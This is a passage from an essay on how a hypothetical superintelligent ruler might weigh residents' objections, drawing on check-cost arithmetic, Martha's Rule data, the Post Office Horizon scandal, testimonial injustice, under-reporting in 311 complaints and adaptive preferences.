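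The self-assessment does badly when it disagrees with the agent because its mistakes are concentrated in those cases. Most of its 880 correct rejections concern conclusions that the agent was going to drop anyway. The agent keeps few conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, and does so because of a signal that isn't available to the self-assessment. Suppose each sound conclusion kept adds one point and each faulty one subtracts one. By following its signal, the agent keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 faulty ones, for a score of 50. If the self-assessment could overrule it, the agent would keep 38 sound conclusions and 1 faulty one, for a score of 37.

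We can extend Agolli's argument to a ruler and its subjects by treating the 1,000 conclusions as objections from the valley, of which 100 are correct. The ruler takes the place of the self-assessment, and the residents take the place of the process that decides what to keep, because they insist on some objections and drop others. The ruler would then be right about 92% of the objections, but wrong about more than half of those it rejected and residents still insisted on. Its 92% is only slightly better than the 90% it would get by rejecting all 1,000 objections without reading them.

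The extension works only if residents are good at knowing when to insist. In the example, they would insist on 95% of the correct objections that the ruler rejected and only 5% of the mistaken ones. If they insisted on half of the mistaken ones, the ruler would be right in 440 of the 497 disputes, or about 89%. Residents might do nearly as well as in the example when they object from private knowledge, like the elderly man who knows how his mornings go, but they would probably do much worse on landslides. Agolli says existing studies suggest that AI agents could also insist much more often on correct objections than on mistaken ones, but don't show that any current system does.

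The ruler can't tell from disagreement alone whether it is right to dismiss objections. Agolli illustrates this with two sets of 1,000 cases. In each set, the self-assessment rejects every conclusion, but the agent keeps 140 anyway. Of those 140, 95 are sound in the first set and only 45 in the second. Overruling the agent would therefore do harm in the first set and good in the second, even though the warnings are equally accurate and the disagreements equally common in both. To justify its dismissals, the ruler would need to know how often it had been right in past disputes of the same kind, which it can know only if somebody investigated some of the objections it dismissed.

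### When a check is worth its cost

Agolli distinguishes a warning that triggers a check from one that cancels a conclusion. In the example, the agent earns one unit for reporting a conclusion to others if the reasoning was sound and loses one if it wasn't. It can first give up 0.2 units for a check that settles whether the reasoning was sound. If it reports all 101 disputed conclusions unchecked, it scores 13. If it withholds them all, it scores zero. If it checks them all and reports the 57 sound ones, it scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. For the 39 conclusions that both processes accept, checking would use up 7.8 units and prevent only one bad report. The self-assessment therefore helps the agent choose which conclusions to check, but it is a poor basis for dropping them.

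A ruler could treat objections in the same way. Agolli notes that a warning can be a good reason to postpone an irreversible action even when the agent is right to keep its belief. The ruler might remain 90% sure that the move is good and still leave the old houses standing until someone has looked at the spring, without giving the objector a veto.

A check is worth making when:

chance of error × chance that the check finds it × harm avoided > cost of the check

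Suppose the chance that the move is a mistake is 1%, a check would find half of such mistakes, and finding one would avoid 50 units of harm. The check would then avoid an average of 0.01 × 0.5 × 50 = 0.25 units of harm, so it is worth running if its burden is smaller than that. If a randomly chosen resident objects and the chance of a mistake rises to about 9%, the same check would avoid an average of about 2.3 units.

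The ruler also has to count the harm that delay could do. Waiting until August to look at the spring takes hardly any work, but the hillside might collapse in June. If there is a 0.1% chance of a collapse before August, and it would do 1,000 units of harm, waiting adds one unit of expected harm. That risk is worth taking when the chance of a mistake is 9%, but not when it is 1%.

Under the same rule, the ruler may gain little by rechecking its own work. Running the same model again uses almost no resources, but it may find only one in a hundred of the errors built into the model, which would make the recheck worth 0.005 units. The ruler also has to estimate its chance of error. If it were wrongly 99.99% sure of its plan, it would value the original check at 0.0025 units and might never carry it out. It would get a better estimate by starting from how often its earlier plans went wrong, provided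 that someone else kept the record.

Checks also raise false alarms. If this one wrongly flagged 5% of good moves, it would produce about ten false alarms for every real mistake it found, because good moves are much more common than mistakes. So a flagged move should usually get a more careful check before anyone cancels it.

### Trials, forecasts and audits

A check helps most when its result doesn't depend on the ruler's model. The simplest way to get such a result is to try the plan on a small scale. The ruler could ask for volunteers, draw lots to decide which of them move first, and keep their old houses ready for a year so they could return if the site turned out badly. Comparing the volunteers who moved with those who stayed would show whether moving had made a difference.

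Small trials are better at finding common harms than rare ones. If the move would badly hurt one resident in a hundred, a trial with 50 people has only about a 40% chance of including anyone it would hurt. With 300 people, the chance is about 95%, though the researchers would still have to notice the harm and see that the move had caused it. A trial can also miss harms that appear only after many years, or only once the whole town has moved. And some harms can't be undone even if the houses are still there. For example, the elderly man could fall on a morning when nobody is next door to notice his curtains.

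When a trial is impossible, the ruler and the objectors can write down predictions in advance about things on which they disagree. The ruler might give a 99% chance that the spring will still be running at the end of August, while the resident gives it 20%. If the spring runs dry, the result favors her account by 80 to 1, since she gave that outcome an 80% chance and the ruler gave it 1%. If it keeps running, the result favors the ruler's account by about 5 to 1. Either way, both of them would adjust their confidence in the two accounts if they were honest, and neither could claim afterwards to have expected the result all along.

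Advance predictions can also test explanations that dismiss an objection by citing the objector's motives. If the ruler thinks a woman objects only because she would lose her orchard, it should predict that she will stop objecting once it offers her an equally good orchard at the new site. If she accepts the orchard and still says the spring runs dry, the ruler's explanation was at best incomplete. However, the ruler could make a prediction that the spring will keep flowing come true by secretly piping in water, and predictions like these can't settle a dispute over whether people should govern themselves.

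With trials and predictions, the ruler still chooses which objections to test, and it is likely to choose those that match doubts it already has. Its worst errors may be ones it doesn't suspect. A random audit avoids this problem because someone other than the ruler draws lots among the objections it has dismissed. Investigators then examine each one drawn as though it might be correct.

The audit can be small. In the example of 1,000 objections, the ruler rejects 940, of which 60 are correct. An audit of 50 rejected objections would find about three correct ones on average, and would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one. The auditors could find more by concentrating on the 101 rejected objections that residents still insisted on. Investigating 20 of those would turn up about 11 correct ones. But the auditors should also sample the rest, because they won't know in advance that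 the objections residents insist on are more likely to be correct. The ruler would learn from the results how often it is wrong in each kind of dispute, which it needs to know to decide how much effort to put into checking the next one.

The main difficulty is finding capable investigators. People can measure a spring or visit an elderly man, but they may not be able to tell whether a superintelligence has misread the geology. A second AI could help, unless it learned from the same records and makes the same mistakes. Investigators might also examine the ruler's internal states. Agolli describes work by Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained a simple classifier to predict from a language model's internal states whether its answers were correct. In one test the classifier scored 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the model's own judgments of its answers scored 0.74. But the classifiers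 did poorly when the researchers tried them on a different set of questions, and people can train one only on answers they already know to be right or wrong.

### Martha's Rule

People who know less medicine than the doctors can now trigger a check in English hospitals. Martha Mills, 13, died in 2021 after developing sepsis in a London hospital. Her family had repeatedly warned staff that she was getting worse. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

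Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can call for an urgent review by clinicians from outside the team treating the patient. Staff should also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. According to *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), an article from the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, callers don't have to diagnose the problem or prove that something is wrong. But they can't insist on a particular test or treatment, so clinicians decide what to do after the review.

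Hospitals received 19,177 calls from September 2024 to July 2026, according to the latest NHS England figures, as reported by Penningtons Manches Cooper. Of these, 5,660 concerned a patient who was acutely deteriorating. In that group, 749 calls led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care, and 2,683 led to some other change in treatment. Altogether, 3,432 calls, or about 18% of all calls, changed the care of a deteriorating patient.

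A more detailed breakdown in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) shows who was calling. It runs only to March 2026, so its totals are lower:

| Caller | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |

Calls from staff, who have medical training, were about twice as likely as calls from families to concern a deteriorating patient. But a hospital that took calls only from staff would have missed 3,183 of the 4,336 calls about deterioration, or 73%. More than a third of the calls that didn't concern acute deterioration raised some other clinical problem, such as a delayed test or a medication issue, so not all of those calls were mistakes.

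Callers also drew attention to patients whom the hospital's standard measurements had not flagged. Nurses combine readings such as heart rate and temperature into an early warning score, and a high score triggers a review. Hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration between June 2025 and March 2026. For 1,816 of these calls (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 1,248 of the 1,816 led to a transfer or another change in treatment. A ruler would want this kind of information from objections because its own instruments would not have supplied it.

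These figures don't show how many patients the rule saved. They have no comparison group, and some of these patients might have got the same treatment an hour later without a call. A change in treatment isn't necessarily an improvement, and the figures don't track what happened to patients afterwards. They count calls, and one patient can account for several. They also don't show how many patients deteriorated without anyone calling, or what other work the reviewing clinicians had to leave. NHS England publishes the figures as management information and warns against using them to compare ways of detecting deterioration. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Patient safety*, researchers have begun a three-year national study of whether the rule makes a difference.

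So far the rule has not overwhelmed hospitals with calls. The busiest month was July 2026, with 1,678 calls, according to LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England*. England has about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month, so that is roughly one call per 900 admissions. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven NHS trusts needed no additional clinical staff, according to NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026), but it received only 69 calls.

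Low use may partly reflect how few people know about the rule. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports that 32% of 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 had heard of it. People with a higher education were four times as likely to know about it as others. Researchers who studied three hospitals also found barriers for people who were isolated, had cognitive impairments or had difficulty with English, some of whom may need the rule most.

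Even a modest success rate could justify the reviews. If only one in ten of the recorded changes in care prevented a serious harm, about 1.8% of calls would have prevented one, and a review would be worthwhile if its burden were less than 1.8% of that harm. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the national study may eventually provide a better estimate.

The independence of the check in Martha's Rule would be harder to reproduce in the valley. The reviewing clinicians have much the same training as the first team, but they haven't already decided that the patient is fine, and they can examine her themselves. A copy of the ruler sent to review an objection would be more like the first doctor rereading his own notes. A better reviewer would be someone who goes to the new site and looks at the spring, even if she knows far less about water than the ruler.

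## Why might the ruler give people's word too little weight?

The hospital staff who treated Martha Mills knew far more medicine than her family did, but they gave the family's warnings too little weight. A superintelligent ruler that has to choose which objections to investigate will also rely on how much it trusts the people who raise them, and it could trust the people of a whole town too little.

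### When disbelief is an injustice

In the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, but her fiancé's father tells her that female intuition is one thing and facts are another. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses this scene in *Testimonial Injustice* to introduce the concept in the title. A speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a hearer believes her less than the evidence warrants, and the deficit is a testimonial injustice if the hearer's prejudice causes it. Fricker allows that the father may mean well and not notice what he is doing, which could also be true of a benevolent ruler.

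Fricker's main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, is accused of raping a white woman. His lawyer shows that her attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. The all-white jury convicts him anyway, and Fricker thinks it is crucial that the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty. They take whatever he does as a sign of guilt. The prosecutor asks why he ran from the house if his conscience was clear, but an innocent black man in that town has as much reason to run as a guilty one, so his running isn't evidence either way.

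A listener can also believe someone too little because of an honest mistake. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up a man she is talking to, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor. She gives little weight to his views on moral philosophy, although he is an ethicist too. Fricker doesn't count this as testimonial injustice, even if the search was careless, because no prejudice lay behind it. If a resident who knows nothing about landslides guesses how fast the hillside is moving, a ruler that gives her guess little weight isn't underrating her.

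Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that a hearer may wrong a speaker even while giving her exactly the credibility she deserves. Suppose the ruler discounts an old man's memory because it assumes old people are confused, and his memory happens to be as bad as the ruler assumes. The ruler's estimate is accurate, but the man might still object to how the ruler reached it.

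The ruler can lose the same information through prejudice or honest error. If it has wrongly recorded a shepherd as an accountant, it may ignore what he says about the spring, just as it would if it despised shepherds. Correcting his record would be enough to fix the error, but a prejudice would distort the ruler's view of every shepherd and could persist however many records were corrected.

### Things people leave out or cannot name

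Speakers adapt to hearers who don't believe them. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), the philosopher Kristie Dotson describes "testimonial smothering", in which a speaker says only what she thinks her audience can take in properly. In Dotson's account, the speaker holds back because the full story would be risky to tell and because the audience is likely to misuse it out of ignorance. *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* applies the idea to patients who don't tell their doctors that they have suffered domestic abuse, even though the doctors might be able to help.

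The elderly man in the valley might tell the ruler only that he would rather not move. He doesn't mention the neighbour who checks his curtains, because he fears the ruler will conclude that he can't live alone and put him in a care home. The ruler could give his words the right weight and still go wrong, because he left out the part that mattered. Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, point out that a speaker who smothers her testimony in this way also makes a decision on her audience's behalf without consulting it. The ruler might have understood the man, but his silence gives it no chance to show that.

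Sometimes people lack the words to explain what has happened to them. Fricker calls it hermeneutical injustice when someone can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because society has no shared concept for it and people like her have had little part in shaping its concepts. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could only say that her reasons were personal, and the officials turned her down. In 1975 she and other women met to plan a campaign and settled on the term "sexual harassment". Even people who have a word for their experience may not be believed. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020) mentions a doctor who dismisses a woman's postpartum depression as "baby blues".

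In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives a reason to expect a much wider gap under a superintelligence. He argues that it would probably have options people could never have thought of, and that human concepts would fit these options badly. Since no human can give an example of such an option, he imagines humans who serve ants. When a fungus strikes the colonies, the humans could develop an antifungal. In one version, they may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they lead infected ants away, and many colonies collapse anyway. In another, the humans found long ago that asking the ants was hopeless, so a council of humans debates what the ants would want if they understood space travel.

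The ants had no concept of what a treatment was, so they could not raise objections that addressed it. Residents' objections to the ruler's plan might likewise miss the point, and the ruler might assume they are confused and ignore them. But the ruler may lack concepts too. Conitzer considers an AI that far surpasses people intellectually but doesn't know what it is like to be human, much as a colour scientist who has lived only in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red. Such a ruler could hear a resident say that she feels "managed", find no corresponding measurable loss, and dismiss the complaint as meaningless.

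People are better placed than ants because they can invent concepts and explain them, as Wood and her colleagues did. Conitzer acknowledges that humans might give useful input, with a lot of help, if superintelligence is only moderately beyond them, but he sees little reason to be confident that it will be.

### Would a superintelligence be prejudiced?

A superintelligence might have none of these faults. It would have no pride to protect, and it could judge far more accurately than a jury how often people are right. Forecasters call someone well calibrated if about 30% of the claims to which she gives a 30% chance turn out to be true. Fricker says that a hearer is obliged to match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is offering the truth, and a well-calibrated ruler seems to do that. If it gave residents' objections little weight, that would be because most of those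 objections were mistaken.

But an estimate can be right on average and badly wrong about one subject. Suppose residents make 900 claims about geology, of which 5% are true, and 100 claims about life under the ruler's policies, of which 80% are true. Altogether, 125 of the 1,000 claims are true. A ruler that gives every claim a 12.5% chance of being true is perfectly calibrated overall, but it believes residents too much about geology and far too little about their own lives.

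A superintelligence would surely think to keep separate records of how reliable people's word is on each subject, but the data for some subjects would be hard to get. It can check a landslide warning by seeing whether the hillside collapses. How a policy feels to live under shows up mainly in what people say, so a ruler that already discounts their word has little other evidence to reveal its mistake. Doctors had a similar problem with knee pain, because the standard X-ray grades missed some of what patients were reporting.

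The ruler's record of past objections may not help either, because the ruler won't learn that an objection was sound if it overrules it without investigating it. Suppose residents make 100 objections a year about daily life, and 30 of them are sound. The ruler thinks that only 10% are sound, so it investigates ten, chosen at random, and finds that three are sound. If it records the other 97 as mistaken, including the 90 it didn't investigate, it will conclude that only 3% were sound. The next year it investigates three objections, finds that about one is sound, and lowers its estimate to 1%, even though 30% are still sound.

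A competent ruler would avoid that bookkeeping error by counting only the objections it had investigated, and three out of ten would point it towards the right answer. But if it thought so little of people's objections that it investigated none, it would learn nothing about their reliability, however intelligent it was. Similarly, a bank that refuses every loan in one neighbourhood never finds out who would have repaid. The ruler could get the missing evidence by auditing a random sample of the objections it dismissed, but a low opinion of people would make those audits look like a waste of time.

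### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of its branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. Horizon had bugs that showed shortfalls when no money was missing. Sub-postmasters who rang the helpline often heard that nobody else was having trouble. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double on her screen while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting, because the Post Office would then drop a theft charge and she hoped to stay out of prison.

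A thief would also have blamed the Horizon computer system, so one such story was weak evidence of a bug. But hundreds of people, most with clean records, told similar stories, and the Post Office could have tested them by properly examining the software. Instead, it treated them as separate cases of dishonesty. Convictions and guilty pleas then made Horizon look more reliable than it was. After winning a trial in 2010, a Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped it would discourage other defendants from attacking Horizon.

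The law made such attacks difficult. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was working properly before a court could rely on its output. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* recounts that Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, the year Horizon arrived, after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a change. Green (2023), in *Computer says guilty*, explains that the repeal brought back an older presumption that computers work correctly, so the defendant had to show that the computer was at fault. Sub-postmasters could hardly do that. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* notes that they could not readily see the effects of Horizon's bugs, and the Post Office and Fujitsu owned the records that might have revealed them.

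Besides the presumption, the Post Office's own conduct was a cause. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal found the convictions of 39 sub-postmasters unsafe and criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon or disclose what it knew. A rule that lets defendants challenge a computer is of limited use if the prosecutor hides the evidence they need.

City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports, citing the public inquiry's first report, that about 1,000 people were prosecuted. Only 50 to 60 of them were not convicted, and some 236 went to prison. The often-quoted figure of 736, given in The Justice Gap's *‘Swift review’ needed of computer evidence*, covers only the prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. The inquiry also linked 13 suicides to the scandal. At least 59 people told the inquiry they had contemplated suicide,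 and ten of them had attempted it, according to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*.

The sub-postmasters took about two decades to prevail. The magazine Computer Weekly first reported their complaints in 2009. More than 500 of them, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office in 2017. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal costs, and in December 2019 a High Court judge ruled that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing the shortfalls. A television drama in January 2024 set off public outrage, and within five months Parliament had passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions at once. The sub-postmasters had been right from the start, but their complaints achieved much more once they had lawyers, a judge's ruling and a large television audience.

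Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, published that first report in July 2025. He found that Fujitsu employees knew about the bugs, that Post Office officials should have known, and that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate." He left the question of blame to a later volume, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that by May 2026 police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution. The police hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could slip by up to five years without more staff.

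The UK has been slow to reform the presumption. In January 2025 the government asked lawyers and other experts, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, whether the rule should change. The consultation has closed, but the presumption was still in force later that year, when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* called for urgent reform. The article also cited revelations that the courts service had covered up a bug in its own software that made evidence disappear or seem lost.

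The Horizon case only partly fits Fricker's account. Prejudice probably played some part, since a document that came to light in 2023 shows that the Post Office told investigators to classify suspects using racist labels. But sub-postmasters of every background met the same disbelief, including many who had been respected in their villages. The Post Office seems to have doubted them largely because it trusted the computer too much. Fricker argues that believing one person too much doesn't usually wrong anyone else, because credibility isn't a scarce good that people have to share. That seems wrong when two accounts contradict each other, as she half concedes when she calls Robinson's trial a zero-sum contest. If Horizon was right about the cash, the sub-postmaster was lying or careless. A ruler that trusted its own records too much could do residents the same kind of harm without thinking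 badly of them.

### AI systems that discount people's word

Researchers have found something close to testimonial injustice in existing AI systems. Fricker observes that a speaker's accent can affect how much a hearer believes him. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested language models for a similar bias by giving them statements in African American English and standard American English. When the models judged hypothetical defendants from these statements alone, they convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard American English. Newer models may do better. But training with human feedback had made the tested models' explicit remarks about black people more positive without removing this bias, so a ruler's polite opinions about residents would be poor evidence that it listened to them fairly.

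The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi describes a case closer to Horizon. Many American doctors use software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, and Pozzi argues that they may trust the score over the patient, who often can't see how the software produced it. The journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in 2021 on a woman with endometriosis who lost her pain treatment, apparently because the software had counted drugs that a vet prescribed for her dogs. Her case shows how a trivial mistake in the records can outweigh what a patient says about her own pain, though a single case can't show how common such errors are.

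Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed argued in 2024 that generative AI can cause hermeneutical injustice as well. A model trained mostly on data from some cultures may describe other people's experiences in terms that don't fit, and if everyone relies on the same few models, those terms can displace better ones. A ruler that summarised the valley's objections under its own headings could do this without meaning to. If no heading covers what the elderly man and his neighbour do for each other, his objection might appear in the summary as "housing preferences".

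### Correcting for disbelief

*Just How Testimonial, Epistemic, Or Correctable Is Testimonial Injustice?* (Auerback, 2021) summarises Fricker's own remedy, which is for hearers to learn to notice when prejudice has lowered their trust in a speaker and to adjust for it. A ruler might be much better at this than people, since it could compare its reactions to the same statement from a thousand imagined speakers. But it would also have to know how much to adjust. If it simply believed everyone more, it would accept more mistaken claims about geology along with more accurate testimony about daily life.

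Elizabeth Anderson argued in 2012 that hearing people fairly requires institutions designed to do so, as well as virtuous individuals. The Horizon case supports her argument, because a kinder investigator would still have seen computer records that contradicted the sub-postmaster, and could have done little for her without someone to examine the software.

One institutional remedy is to make whoever relies on a system prove that it works. The old British rule required this, but it was easy to satisfy. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly. Restoring the rule might therefore have saved few sub-postmasters unless they could also inspect the error logs. In the valley, the ruler would have to open its records on the spring to someone who acted for the residents and could understand the records.

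Objectors also need to be able to find each other. A sub-postmaster who believed she was the only one with a shortfall had some reason to doubt herself, and Wood found a name for what had happened to her only by talking to other women. A public register of complaints would help with both problems. It could record each person's account before showing them anyone else's, so that people don't copy one another.

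Neither remedy would persuade the elderly man to mention his curtains. He would need a promise that the ruler won't use what he says to put him in a care home, and a reason to believe it. Keeping the promise might sometimes be a mistake, because he could be in danger living alone. But if the ruler breaks it even once for someone's own good, his neighbours will be more careful about what they say.

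## Does an absence of complaints show that people are content?

Suppose the ruler moves a town, and a year later almost nobody complains. The residents may be content, or they may have adapted, so that they no longer want what they lost. They may also be afraid to complain or think that complaining is useless. The ruler couldn't tell which from the number of complaints alone.

Even real contentment doesn't show that nothing is wrong. Someone with undiagnosed high blood pressure can be perfectly content.

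### What a complaint rate measures

If only people who have suffered a harm complain about it, then:

complaint rate = share of people harmed × share of those people who notice and speak

Suppose a policy harms 10% of the people in one town and half of them complain. The complaint rate is 5%. In another town the policy harms 40% of people, but only one in twenty of them complains, so the rate is 2%. A ruler that sent help to the town with the higher complaint rate would choose the one where the policy harmed a smaller share of people. If harmed people in the second town became as willing to complain as those in the first, their town's complaint rate would rise to 20% with no increase in harm.

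Fear also reduces how much the ruler can learn from silence. In the earlier example, 20% of residents would object to a bad move and 2% to a good one, and one randomly chosen resident's silence raised the odds that the move was good from 99:1 to about 121:1. If fear silences nine in ten of those objectors, whether or not the move is good, only 2% would speak up against a bad move and 0.2% against a good one. An objection is still ten times as likely if the move is bad, so it should be as strong a sign of a bad move as before. But silence now raises the odds that the move is good only to about 101:1.

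### Estimating problems that nobody reports

New York's 311 service takes over 3 million reports a year about problems such as potholes and fallen trees. If a neighbourhood reports few fallen branches, it may have few of them, or its residents may seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate these explanations by using duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists. The speed at which other people then report the same problem shows how readily people in that area report things:

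reporting rate = further reports ÷ days observed after the first report

The count of further reports stops when the city inspects or works on the problem, or after a fixed period. In the simplest version of the model, reports arrive at random at a steady rate, and the average wait for the first report is 1 divided by that rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 further reports arrive over 1,000 days of observation. The rate is 0.05 a day, so the average wait is 20 days. If such a problem lasts 30 days, the chance that nobody ever reports it is e^(−0.05 × 30), or about 22%. For every 78 problems in the city's records, about 22 others would have gone unreported. Liu and colleagues estimated delays and did not count unreported problems, but the same model implies both.

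They applied the method to reports about New York's street trees. For trees of average size and problems of equal severity, they estimated these average waits before the first report:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The gap was wider between smaller areas, with some neighbourhoods reporting three times as fast as others. In New York, areas with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents tended to report faster. The most dangerous problems took a median of about 2 days from start to repair in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, partly because the city also responded more slowly in Queens.

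The method needs problems that many people can come across and report independently, such as a fallen tree but not a cold flat. In *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million complaints about heating and hot water. They used features of each building, such as the age of its boiler, to estimate how likely it was to have a problem, and features of its neighbourhood to estimate how likely a household was to call about one. The number of flats also affects whether anyone in a building calls. If each household without heat has a 5% chance of calling, a building with 50 flats will produce at least one call 92% of the time, but a building with three flats will do so only 14% of the time.

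Their estimates depend on the assumption that an old boiler affects the heating but not people's willingness to call, and nobody has inspected every building to check. The elderly man's loss would be even harder to estimate, because he and his neighbour may be the only people who know about it, and boiler records would give no sign of it.

Inspections that don't depend on complaints are a better check. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million inspections, leaving out inspections that complaints had probably prompted. Where inspectors found similar conditions, richer and whiter neighbourhoods reported more. Predictions based on both sources correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspectors' ratings as predictions based on reports alone. But inspection ratings covered only 5 of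 the 139 types of problem.

The ruler could also compare reports from neighbouring streets. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used the fact that problems such as floods cluster. If the streets on both sides report flooded basements, silence from the street between them is suspicious. The ruler would still need these corrections even with better software for sorting complaints. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) warns that a system for ranking New York complaints inherits the gaps in who reports unless someone corrects them first.

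### Reported illness in Kerala and Bihar

People can also fail to report a problem because they don't recognise it as one. The economist Amartya Sen (2002), in *Health*, compared how much illness people report in different Indian states. Kerala had India's longest life expectancy, about 74 years, and by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had low life expectancy, poor hospitals and schools, and one of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans reported even higher rates of each disease than people in Kerala. Anyone who relied on these reports alone would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three.

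Sen attributed this to education and medical care, which help people recognise that a condition is treatable and not simply part of life. The gap remained in 2018, when people in Kerala reported 294 illnesses per 1,000 population, against 79 in India as a whole, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*.

Some of the gap may be real, because people who live longer have more time to develop chronic diseases. *Wealth related inequalities in self reported morbidity* (Prinja, Jeyashree and colleagues, 2015) used data from Bihar and Kerala to examine whether the shift from infectious to chronic disease could help explain why richer people report more illness. *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) challenged Sen more directly. It found that Indians with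 no education reported more ill health than the most educated, the opposite of what we would expect if deprivation mainly made people less likely to notice illness.

Comparing states or social classes can't settle this, because nobody knows how ill each group really is. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's reports with diagnostic tests on the same people, and found that the reports substantially understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so this is good evidence that people miss harms, but weaker evidence that they have grown used to them. The paper also notes that people's ratings of their overall health predict mortality fairly well. A ruler could reasonably trust residents who say they feel well and still test them for diseases they may not have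 noticed.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In the early 1980s the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to question whether people having what they want is enough to make a society just. Denying the fox grapes it no longer wants doesn't frustrate any of its wants, but it stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning one that someone forms by adjusting to a lack of better options.

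Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, who were generally worse off. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes Indian women who had lived without reliable clean water and had apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to question their conditions, they began asking local officials for water and electricity. They told her the biggest change was that "we are cleaner now." A ruler that judged the programme by complaints would have scrapped it, because the women complained more as their lives improved.

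Nussbaum concludes that a government should secure certain basic capabilities, such as being able to live in good health, and not simply satisfy people's existing preferences. She admits in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that this means going against what many women have wanted for themselves.

The philosopher Serene Khader also thinks that deprivation can distort what people want, but warns against concluding that deprived people can't judge their own lives. A woman may have adapted to eating last in her family and still be a shrewd judge of whom to trust with money. Outsiders may also mistake a choice between bad options for a distorted preference. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who can't feed her daughter and arranges for her to marry a man with a steady income. The mother thinks this is better than starving, even though she doesn't think it is a good life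 for a girl. A ruler that tried to correct her values would not fix the actual problem, which is that she can't feed her daughter.

Adapting isn't always a mistake, either. A runner who injures her knee may take up swimming and come to love it. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that talk of adaptive preferences makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good.

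### Fear and hopelessness

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference one doesn't privately hold (*Sparks and prairie fires*, 1989). In his model, a person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of pretending. Joining the opposition becomes more rewarding as more people join it, so each person's decision depends on what others do.

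Suppose ten residents all privately oppose the ruler's plan. One will complain whatever the others do. Two will complain once they see two complaints, and the other seven each need to see a different number, from three up to nine. The ruler receives only one complaint. If one of the residents waiting for two complaints needed to see only one, she would join in, then the other would, and soon all ten would be complaining, even though nobody's opinion of the plan had changed.

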